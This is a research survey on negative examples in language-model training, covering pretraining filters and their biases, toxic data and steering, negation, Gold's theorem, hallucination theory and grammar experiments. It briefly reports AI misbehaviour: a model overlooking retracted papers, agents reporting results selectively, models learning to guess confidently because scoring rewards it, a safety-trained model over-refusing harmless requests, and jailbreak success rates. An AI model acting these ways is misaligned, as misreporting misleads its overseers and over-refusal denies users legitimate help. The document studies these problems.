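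There is better evidence that language models overlook problems in existing papers. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. None of the reports mentioned these problems. An AI scientist built on such a model could treat a discredited finding as support for its next experiment.

Selective reporting should be easier to detect in agents than in people, because software can automatically save every run an agent makes, including the failures. If journals required these logs, reviewers could count the attempts before the reported result, and the failed runs would be available as training data.

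## What do pretraining filters remove, and how does that change the model?

Unpublished experiments are only a small part of the text that never reaches a language model. Before pretraining, engineers delete most of the web text they collect, because it is badly formatted, repetitive or offensive. Some of the deleted text is a negative example in the sense that it shows unwanted behaviour, such as abuse, but much of the rest has nothing to do with failure.

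The reassuring result about selection on inputs doesn't apply here, because a pretraining filter changes the very distribution of text that the model learns.

### From web crawl to training text

Most pipelines start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The steps vary in order, and some pipelines skip one or two of them, but they usually include the following:

1. Software extracts the main text of each page and drops menus, headers, footers and advertisements. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also excludes 4.6 million blocked domains and pages with suspicious words in their addresses.

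2. A classifier guesses the language of each page. RefinedWeb drops pages whose best guess scores below 0.65, which usually have no natural text. C4, a popular English corpus built from a 2019 crawl, keeps only pages that are English with at least 99% probability.

3. Simple rules remove text that doesn't look like prose. C4 drops lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in punctuation, and then pages with fewer than five sentences.

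4. Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text.

5. A quality classifier scores the pages, and engineers keep those with high scores.

6. A list of banned words or another classifier removes obscene, hateful or sexual pages.

Simple rules remove most of the text that pretraining filters delete. In the pipeline for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, rules about length removed 40% of the pages and rules about symbols removed another 22%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that rules imitating RefinedWeb's left only 13% of the text.

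In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without its banned-word list and counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the banned-word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

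The word list removed about 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining tokens. The deleted documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. A single banned word deletes the whole document, so long documents are much more likely to be removed. If each thousand words of ordinary text had a 5% chance of containing a banned word, the list would delete 2.5% of 500-word pages and 64% of 20,000-word reports.

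### How a quality classifier scores a page

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method. Engineers choose a small reference set of text they consider good, then train a classifier to distinguish it from pages in the crawl. An ideal classifier would give page x the score

**s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))**

where p_ref(x) is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_crawl(x) is how common it is in the crawl. The engineers then keep a fixed fraction of the crawl, such as the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

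Suppose recipes make up 10% of both the reference set and the crawl, while physics lessons make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl. The filter would score recipes 0.5 and physics lessons 0.91. With a threshold of 0.9, it would delete every recipe, even though the reference set has ten times as many recipes as physics lessons. A page must both resemble the reference set and differ from the rest of the crawl to score well.

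The formula does not measure whether a page is true. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The filter's reference set included Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They used the rebuilt filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores.

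The filter also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored, on average, at least 50 percentage points higher than essays on any other question.

A well-written paper about a failed experiment should therefore pass a quality classifier about as easily as one about a success, so these classifiers probably add little to publication bias. They also do little to filter out failures that look like successes, such as a speed-up measured against a weak baseline.

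### Whose text the older filters removed

Gururangan and colleagues then applied the rebuilt filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each effect was small. Scores rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, after adjusting for length and pronouns.

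C4's word list had much more uneven effects. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by vocabulary and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In a sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

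The word list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels come from a model trained on tweets, and it may be less accurate on web pages. African American English makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus and would have made up only about 0.1% without the list. Most of the shortage existed before this step, because of other filters or because the crawl contained so little.

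Image filters can have similar effects. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined a filter that uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption matches an image, to keep the best-matching 30% of image-caption pairs. The filter kept 48% of pairs with English captions, raising their share of the data from 36% to about 57%. Pairs whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than pairs mentioning other groups, even though nobody had designed the filter to detect offensive material.

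In images with a single face, software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. The software makes mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warn that some groups may appear on websites with worse captions. The filter would widen the gap in the training data whatever the reason.

The percentages in these audits describe filters from 2019 to 2023. Newer reference sets are different. DCLM, a widely used corpus from 2024, uses Reddit explanations and a collection of synthetic chatbot training data. But the effects of old filters persist because engineers reuse filtered corpora. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Its engineers relied on the filters already applied to DCLM and other public corpora. From one of these corpora, they kept only pages with an educational score of at least 3, which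 made up about a quarter of that corpus.

### What quality filtering improves

Filtering helps models answer exam questions. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on smaller and smaller fractions of a web corpus. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter, but with a filter based on mathematical web pages, it dropped when the fraction became too small. *TBDFiltering* (2026) found a similar benefit with a different filter. Models trained on 172 billion selected tokens did better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample of the same web data.

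Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether filtering works by giving the model more text like the reference set, which is the usual explanation. They measured how well each model predicted the reference text. With most reference sets, moderate filtering helped and strict filtering hurt. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl, even though their exam scores improved.

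This can happen because, under the scoring formula, strict filtering keeps pages that resemble the most distinctive part of the reference set and removes pages that resemble the part it shares with the ordinary web. In the recipe example, a model trained on the filtered pages would become better at physics lessons and worse at recipes. The distinctive part is also closer to exam questions than the shared part is.

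In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used the filter to select a fifth of the crawl, then used that fifth as a new reference set. A model trained on that fifth answered 50.1% of the questions correctly, while a model trained on the top 1% from a second round of filtering answered 53.8%. They conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text, and that its scores are best understood as a measure of how closely a page resembles the tests. Models trained on high-scoring pages were not generally better at predicting low-scoring ones.

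These results come from small models that never ran out of filtered text. The top 1% of the crawl's roughly 32 trillion tokens would be about 320 billion, fewer than the OPEN-1B run used. A larger model trained for longer would have to repeat pages or accept a looser filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared standard filters with looser ones and describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier experiment that found aggressive filtering made models worse on a wide range of tasks. The right amount of filtering probably depends on how much text is available and how long the model trains.

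### Toxic text: harder to recognise, easier to avoid

Toxic text is a clearer case of a missing negative example, because engineers remove it for being bad. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. To filter out toxic documents, they used Perspective, a service that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups. They removed documents that scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3.

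Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic text, but they were worse at recognising it and at answering questions on most topics. The team fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing recognition, so fine-tuning did not fully make up for seeing little toxic text in pretraining.

Quality filtering, by contrast, improved the models' answers even though it left less text to train on, but it also made the models produce more toxic text. This makes sense because toxic documents had higher quality scores on average. Books, for example, contained high-quality text but were also the most toxic source.

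In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic text in pretraining could help make the final model less toxic. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus 0% to 25% from the anonymous forum 4chan, with two copies for each amount.

They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity: a prompt asking for respectful answers, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, and steering. Steering uses labelled examples to find patterns of activity inside the model that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then pushes the model away from the toxic pattern as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

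| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
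| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 before treatment, but less toxic after each of the treatments. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again with larger amounts.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity with patterns it also uses for unrelated things, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those too. They suggest that more toxic examples make the pattern more distinct. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of the model trained on 25% 4chan data were about one percentage point better at detecting toxic text.

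The steering results look better in the table than they are, because the same setting damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. Strong steering almost halved the typical probability the 4chan model gave to the correct next token in ordinary web text. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, which left the two about equally good at predicting text. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

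The evidence for the DPO result is stronger. After DPO, the 4chan model's toxicity score on Real Toxicity Prompts was less than half the clean model's, and the two models predicted text almost equally well. The 4chan data made little difference with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on good answers alone. Toxic text in pretraining may be most useful when later training also includes replies marked as worse.

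Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 77 times on the 4chan model and 92 times on the clean one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper calls its answer on whether to filter toxic data "definitive", which is too strong for a test of one small model, one forum and about 20 billion tokens of clean text. The experiment also tests deliberately adding toxic text rather than turning off a filter, because ordinary web text doesn't contain 10% 4chan posts. The paper does warn that the best amount for other models has to be found by experiment.

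### Deleting harmful text or explaining it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) make one of the strongest cases for controlling harmful text before the model learns from it. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had rated for harm and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. In safety tests of their 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of attacks that produced harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard language tests didn't suffer, though the model refused somewhat too many harmless requests.

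Deletion was only part of the method, so the 30-point drop doesn't measure the effect of deletion. The team also:

- had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain the risks, producing 100 billion tokens of new text,
- turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and says why, and then turned those conversations into educational articles,
- inserted a special tag into other harmful passages, so that the model could later avoid words likely to lead to the tag.

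All three changes give the model evidence that something is harmful. Ordinary filters can remove that evidence along with the harmful text. For example, a court judgment might quote a racial slur to explain why it was harassment. C4's word-list filter would delete the judgment as well as the original insult, so the model would lose an example of someone explaining what was wrong with the insult.

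Rewriting can also remove facts. In one example from Maini and colleagues, a museum-style caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. The printed part of the conversation explains that lynchings were wrong and connected to racism, but leaves out the place and the date. A model trained on many such rewrites could learn the right attitude toward events like these but learn fewer facts about them.

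Labeling training text as toxic or non-toxic without rewriting it has had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested a method that adds a sentence before each training text saying whether the text is toxic, and later prompts the model with the non-toxic version of that sentence. The method cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on Toxigen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Maini et al. and Li et al. both observe that training a finished model to behave well tends to hide harmful behaviour without removing it. Maini et al. therefore want to keep a model from learning raw harmful text in the first place, whereas Li et al. conclude that it should learn the concept of toxicity clearly enough for engineers to suppress it.

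The better approach depends partly on who controls the finished model. Steering and prompts work only while someone applies them, and anyone who downloads a model's parameters can leave them out. Without them, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering the pretraining data of models that people can download, because the resulting safeguards resist tampering. Someone can undo a refusal with more training, but to add knowledge the model never had, they have to supply it.

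The case for deleting harmful text from pretraining data also depends on the kind of harm, and is stronger for dangerous instructions than for offensive language. A model that moderates a forum has to recognise insults, which it can hardly learn to do without examples. But it can learn to recognise a request for help with a weapon without training on detailed instructions for making one.

### Captions rarely say what is absent

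Some negative information is missing because nobody wrote it down. A person who posts a photograph of a dog on a beach might caption it "dog on a beach", but probably wouldn't add "no umbrella". Many captions in image datasets are alt text, which web pages include for people who can't see the image. Hong and colleagues note that websites often write alt text to attract search engines, which is another reason to list what is in the picture.

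CLIP and similar models learn by matching each image to its own caption and separating it from the captions of other images. If almost every caption lists only what is in the image, the model can do this well while ignoring the word "no". A model that ignores "no" will match "a beach with no people" to pictures of crowded beaches.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduces two tests of how well models handle negation. In one, a model must find images that contain one thing and lack another. In the other, it must choose the right description from several that differ only in which things are described as present or absent. A language model picked absent objects that were plausible for the scene, and an object detector checked that they were absent where the dataset didn't already list what was in the image. According to *Bi-MCQ* (2026), even the best models did little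 better than chance and strongly tended to treat negated statements as affirmative.

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 7,379 negated questions about images, each with two possible answers. The models did much worse than on the original questions. As models grew larger, their accuracy first fell and then rose. The fall would make sense if the models were ignoring "not". A small model that guesses would get about 50% right. A larger one that could answer 80% of the original questions would get only 20% of the negated versions right, because it would answer the original questions instead.

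*Bi-MCQ* reports that researchers have tried adding captions that say what is absent, but that models still do worse when a description contains a negation. It concludes that the problem lies in how models compare images with text, not just in a shortage of data.

But the two causes are hard to separate. If training compares "a beach with no people" with "a plate of pasta", the model can find the right image from the word "beach" alone, without learning "no". The training data also needs a near miss, such as "a beach with people", as the wrong caption for the same image. Adding negated captions without such alternatives would be a weak test of whether more data can help.

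CLIP-based filtering could also make captions with negation scarcer. If the filter ignored "no", it would give "a street with no cars" a low score for a photograph of an empty street, because the caption mentions cars and the photograph contains none. It might then delete one of the few captions from which a later model could learn negation. Hong and colleagues compared pass rates by demographic group, language and website, so their results don't show whether this happens. An easy test would be to compare the pass rates of accurate captions with and without negation.

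## Can a model learn what is false from correct examples alone?

Most captions list only what a picture contains, and most training text likewise doesn't mark false statements as false. Linguists have long asked how children learn grammar under similar conditions, since children hear many grammatical sentences but adults seldom tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. Mathematical work on this problem shows that some things can't be learned from correct examples alone, but that it is often possible to learn to produce new correct examples.

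### Gold's theorem

Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) treats a language as a set of valid strings, which can be sentences, numbers or anything else one can write down. The learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. It sees every valid string at least once, one at a time and in any order, and guesses a language after each. It succeeds if its guess is right from some point on, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point.

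Suppose the strings are positive whole numbers. The candidates are every finite set of these numbers, such as {2, 7, 40}, plus the infinite set of all of them. An opponent can defeat any learner that knows these candidates. The opponent shows the number 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, then shows 1 and 2 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the opponent repeats the same numbers forever, and the learner has failed to identify a finite set. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the opponent eventually shows every number, so the true set is the infinite one, but the learner has kept guessing finite sets.

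The problem disappears if the learner also sees the invalid numbers, labelled as invalid. It can guess the infinite set until an invalid number appears, and from then on guess the set of valid numbers it has seen so far. If the true set is {2, 7, 40}, the guess is right once those three numbers and any invalid number have appeared. If the true set is the infinite one, no invalid number ever appears, so the first guess is right.

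The labels matter because valid examples can correct a guess that is too small but not one that is too large. If the learner guesses {1, 2} and the true set is larger, it will eventually see a valid number outside its guess. But if it guesses all the numbers and the true set is {1, 2}, every valid example will fit its guess.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) corrects several misreadings of this result. The theorem is about the list of candidate languages, not the complexity of any one language. If no two candidates share a string, the learner can identify the language from the first string it sees, even with infinitely many candidates. The theorem also covers every possible learner, so a better memory or clever preferences among the candidates don't help.

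A shorter list of candidates helps. Without the infinite set, the learner in the example could always guess exactly the numbers it had seen and would succeed without invalid examples. Some linguists conclude that children must be born with limits on which grammars they consider.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which lists of candidates let a learner succeed from valid strings alone. Roughly, each candidate must have a finite sample of strings that no smaller candidate within it fully contains. The infinite set in the example has no such sample, because any finite sample of it is itself a candidate.

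### Generating valid strings

A language model only has to produce valid text, not identify the rules of its language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) keep Gold's setup but ask the learner for a valid string it hasn't seen. They require every candidate language to be infinite so that the learner never runs out of strings. They prove that a learner can eventually generate valid, unseen strings for any list of candidates, including infinite lists for which identification is impossible.

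One of their examples uses sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers, some with a starting point and some that extend forever in both directions. A learner that has seen 5 and 8 can safely output 11, 14 and 17, since every such sequence that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers. But no learner can always work out which sequence it is seeing, because it can't rule out that the sequence starts just below the smallest number seen so far.

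Other lists offer no string that is certain to be valid. For these, Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a more general method. After seeing t strings, the learner:

1. takes the first t candidates and drops any that lack a string it has seen,

2. marks each remaining candidate that lies entirely inside every remaining candidate before it,

3. outputs an unseen string from the last marked candidate.

Suppose the listed candidates are all positive numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of four, in that order, and the true language is the even numbers. After the learner sees 4, 8 and 12, all three candidates remain and are marked. The learner uses the multiples of four and outputs 16, which is valid. A simpler learner that kept the first remaining candidate would use all positive numbers and could keep producing odd numbers forever.

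In general, the true language eventually gets a mark and keeps it, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole language is ruled out once a string it lacks appears. Every marked candidate after the true language is a subset of it, so from then on the learner's strings are valid.

The proof sets no limit on how long this takes when the list is infinite. Until the learner succeeds, it may produce invalid strings without being told which ones are invalid. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give another method that always works after a fixed number of examples. Their learner has access to everything it has seen, whereas *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies learners with limited memory.

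### Validity against breadth

The learner in the last example produces valid output but misses half of the even numbers until an example such as 6 appears. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a tension between validity (producing only valid strings) and breadth (covering the full range of them). They compare a lack of breadth to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

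Another list shows why a learner can't always have both. Every candidate contains all the even numbers. One also contains all the odd numbers, while each of the others contains only the odd numbers up to some limit. A learner that outputs only even numbers is always right. But suppose it has seen the odd numbers up to 9. If it outputs 11, it will be wrong if the limit is 9. If it waits to see each odd number in the examples before outputting it, it will never produce a new one, even if all of them are valid. A single label marking 11 as invalid would show that the limit is 9.

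Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this trade-off was unavoidable, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) took up the question later that year. The trade-off is unavoidable for many lists of candidates, where any model that generalises beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) describes the question as resolved for a large family of language models.

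The result depends on how breadth is defined. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, note that generation is as hard as identification under some definitions. Another requirement, representative generation, is achievable for every list. They also cite work showing that negative examples help a model produce a broad range of valid strings without invalid ones.

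### Detecting hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a detector program can determine if a model hallucinates. In their setup, the "language" is the set of all true statements. The detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. To succeed, it must reach a point after which it is always right about whether the model produces anything false.

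A detector given only true statements can provably learn to recognize false ones in a model's output exactly when a learner could identify the language, meaning the full set of true statements. A program that can identify the language can compare the model's output with it. Conversely, a program with a working detector can identify the language by running the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's output. The detector rejects candidates that contain false statements, and the program drops candidates that lack a true statement when that statement appears. The first candidate to survive both checks is eventually the true language.

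Given every possible statement, labelled true or false, a detector can always catch a model that hallucinates. It goes through the statements and checks whether the model produces any of the false ones. If the model does, the detector will eventually reach one.

This result has limited practical use because the detector needs a label for every possible statement, and the proof sets no limit on how many labels it must read. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. They present the result as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but human judges label only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and the theorem doesn't show that a detector can generalise from those to new ones.

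This definition of detection is also stricter than most people need, because a model that produces one falsehood in a billion statements counts as hallucinating, just like one that is wrong half the time. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could instead detect when the rate of falsehoods exceeds some threshold.

Detectors can catch some hallucinations without labelled falsehoods. Karbasi and colleagues describe one called SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning sign. It will miss an error that the model repeats every time. Another detector, a classifier trained on a model's internal activity using sentences labelled true or false, significantly outperformed methods based on the model's probabilities.

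### Why pretrained models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze error rates in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, rather than what is possible in the long run. Their main theorem is about base models, which have been through pretraining but no further training. They show that such a model should produce errors even if every statement in its training text is true.

They start with a hypothetical test in which a classifier must separate valid statements from invalid ones. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

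**err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ**

Here err is the share of the language model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the "Is it valid?" test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements that the classifier accepts and how often such statements occur in the training text.

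The proof follows from the two ways in which the classifier can be wrong:

- If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. So the model produces such errors more often than they come up among the random errors in the test.

- If it rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all the rejected valid statements together get at most |V|/|E|. Any further probability that the training text gives them must either go to errors or show up in δ.

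Suppose a model answers questions about people's birthdays. It has learned the answers to 80% of the questions, and for the rest it guesses evenly among 365 dates. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364. The classifier is always right about the birthdays the model has learned. For the others, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the correct ones, which gives it an error rate of 50% on these questions. Its error rate over all the questions is therefore 10%. By the theorem, the model's own error rate must be at least 19.7%, and it is in fact 19.9%.

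The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to the questions it can't answer. But if the training text always gives a date, the model would then differ from the text on a fifth of the questions, so δ would be 20% and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors. Pretraining discourages such answers because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text.

So the theorem doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training can also change a model's calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

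For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts do so, they expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The model may well remember those facts, but by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, their share is an estimate of how often the next question will be about someone who isn't in the training data.

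The exact theorem is weaker unless there is a great deal of data, because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and some smaller terms. For a well-calibrated model, this reduces the 20% to about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the result, which didn't cover questions or "I don't know" answers.

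A lack of negative examples is not the main cause of these errors. Learning that someone was not born on 7 March leaves 364 possible dates, much as knowing one wrong position for a halogen atom does little to identify the right one. The hypothetical classifier could train on labelled errors and still fail on birthdays it had never seen. Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, even though nobody labels the misspellings in their training text. Negative examples may be more useful for teaching a model when to say "I don't know".

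### Grading that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine use this scoring. If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, it will score about 30 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know" every time. Kalai and colleagues argue that training models to do well on such tests teaches them to guess.

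They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, such as 50%, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point, so guessing on those 100 questions would score about −40. At 90%, the penalty is nine points. Answering raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

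The usual scoring rates a wrong answer no worse than an honest "I don't know". Training on those scores therefore doesn't favor the honest answer, however many wrong answers the model produces. The proposed penalty for wrong answers would make them useful negative examples.

The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which the new scoring reduced hallucinations. Developers can already penalise wrong answers during training, however the public tests are scored, so the tests' influence depends on how closely developers train their models to match them.

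### How far the theorems reach

The proofs by Gold and by Karbasi and colleagues assume that the learner sees only valid strings. Real text also contains many negative examples, such as an encyclopedia entry explaining that a popular belief is false, or a reply explaining why a programmer's code crashes. However, models don't always absorb statements that something is false. Real text also contains falsehoods that nobody has corrected, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates further.

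A statement's absence from the examples can also be evidence that it is false. In the example with even and odd numbers, suppose odd numbers above 9 would make up 1% of the examples if they were valid. The chance of seeing none in 1,000 random examples would then be about 0.004%, so a learner could reasonably conclude they are invalid.

Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also hold for random data, so random examples alone don't remove the problem. The learner also needs a rough estimate of how often a valid string would appear. It might have one for a famous person's marriage, which many people would have written about, but an estimate is harder to get for an obscure person's birthday or an unreported chemical reaction.

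Gold's theorem also describes the worst case. It shows that every learner will fail on some language and order of examples, but English or chemistry may be much easier to learn. So a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular language model needs labelled mistakes. Finding out takes experiments, such as those in which Hamdan and Yuret measured gains from wrong answers.

### Early experiments with bad grammar

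Two experiments from 2020 tested the use of negative examples to teach models grammar. They mainly used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that transformers have replaced in most language models, so the experiments' results are now mostly of historical interest.

In *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on ordinary English. They also built a much simpler model, which chooses each word based on the previous two, to generate nonsense such as "desire for pork tends to lock in business long-term". As the LSTMs got larger or trained on more English, they became better at predicting both real text and the nonsense. More rounds of training had the same effect at first, but later the LSTMs began to get worse at predicting the nonsense.

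Wick and colleagues conclude that models trained only on valid text generalise too far. But their nonsense text consists of short sequences taken from real English, so almost any model that learns English will get better at predicting it. That improvement doesn't mean the models rated nonsense above real sentences.

The team then trained the LSTMs to give the nonsense a low probability and tested whether the models matched verbs to their subjects. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular noun "cabinet" could mislead a model into preferring "is". The table shows how often the largest LSTM preferred the wrong verb, by the number of misleading nouns.

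| Misleading nouns | Test sentences | Error, English only | Error, nonsense penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146,256 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 51,714 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 9,151 | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 1,942 | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 546 | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 161 | 12.9% | 7.0% |

The penalty cut errors by 46% on the 161 hardest sentences. But it increased errors on sentences with no misleading nouns, which are far more common, so the error rate across all sentences rose from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Wick and colleagues explain that when the subject and verb are close together, the short word sequences that the penalty discourages are a good guide to grammar. The method made little difference to GPT-2, an early transformer, after fine-tuning on the same kind of sentences, changing its error rate by at most half a percentage point.

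In *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, Noji and Takamura (2020) used negative examples that were almost correct. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made each one ungrammatical by changing one word, for example by replacing "is" with "are" in "An industrial park with several companies is located...". They then trained the LSTM to give the correct word a much higher probability than the incorrect one.

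Training the model to compare the wrong word with the right one raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 99.0% on sentences with a long phrase between the subject and the second verb, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and are twenty three years old". The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising the wrong word without this comparison raised accuracy only to 90.0%. The way a model trains on negative examples can therefore matter a great deal.

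Noji and Takamura acknowledge that these gains are partly unsurprising because the negative examples directly targeted the skill in the test. To check how well the skill transferred, they left out negative examples for every verb in the test. Accuracy on the same sentences was 90.8%, which kept about half of the original gain. When they left out all the negative examples with that sentence structure, accuracy was 90.1%. Much of the loss involved the verb "like", which is more often a preposition in ordinary text.

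Models still had difficulty with sentences such as "The authors that the chef likes laugh", where another subject and verb come between "authors" and "laugh". Negative examples raised accuracy on these from 84.5% to 93.7%. Adding hundreds of thousands of training sentences with this structure helped, but the best result on a matched set of sentences was 97.1%, compared with 99.8% for "The authors that like the chef laugh". Noji and Takamura suspect a limitation of LSTMs, since the models had seen plenty of both correct and incorrect examples.

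## How much do wrong answers teach a language model?

In the 2020 grammar experiments, a small network learned more from a wrong word when training compared it with the right word than when training only penalised it. Researchers have since run similar experiments on models with billions of parameters, mostly with science and maths questions, where a program can check each answer. They usually compare training that uses wrong answers with some form of positive-only training, often rejection sampling, which discards the model's wrong answers.

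### Where the probability goes

On the earlier exam question "Which substance is a compound?", a model might give table salt (the right answer) a probability of 30%, salt water 60% and chlorine 10%. Training can use the wrong answer "salt water" in at least four ways.

Engineers can train a second copy of the model on wrong answers alone. Both copies use the ordinary loss, −log p(answer | question), and the score of a candidate answer is

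log p₊(answer | question) − log p₋(answer | question)

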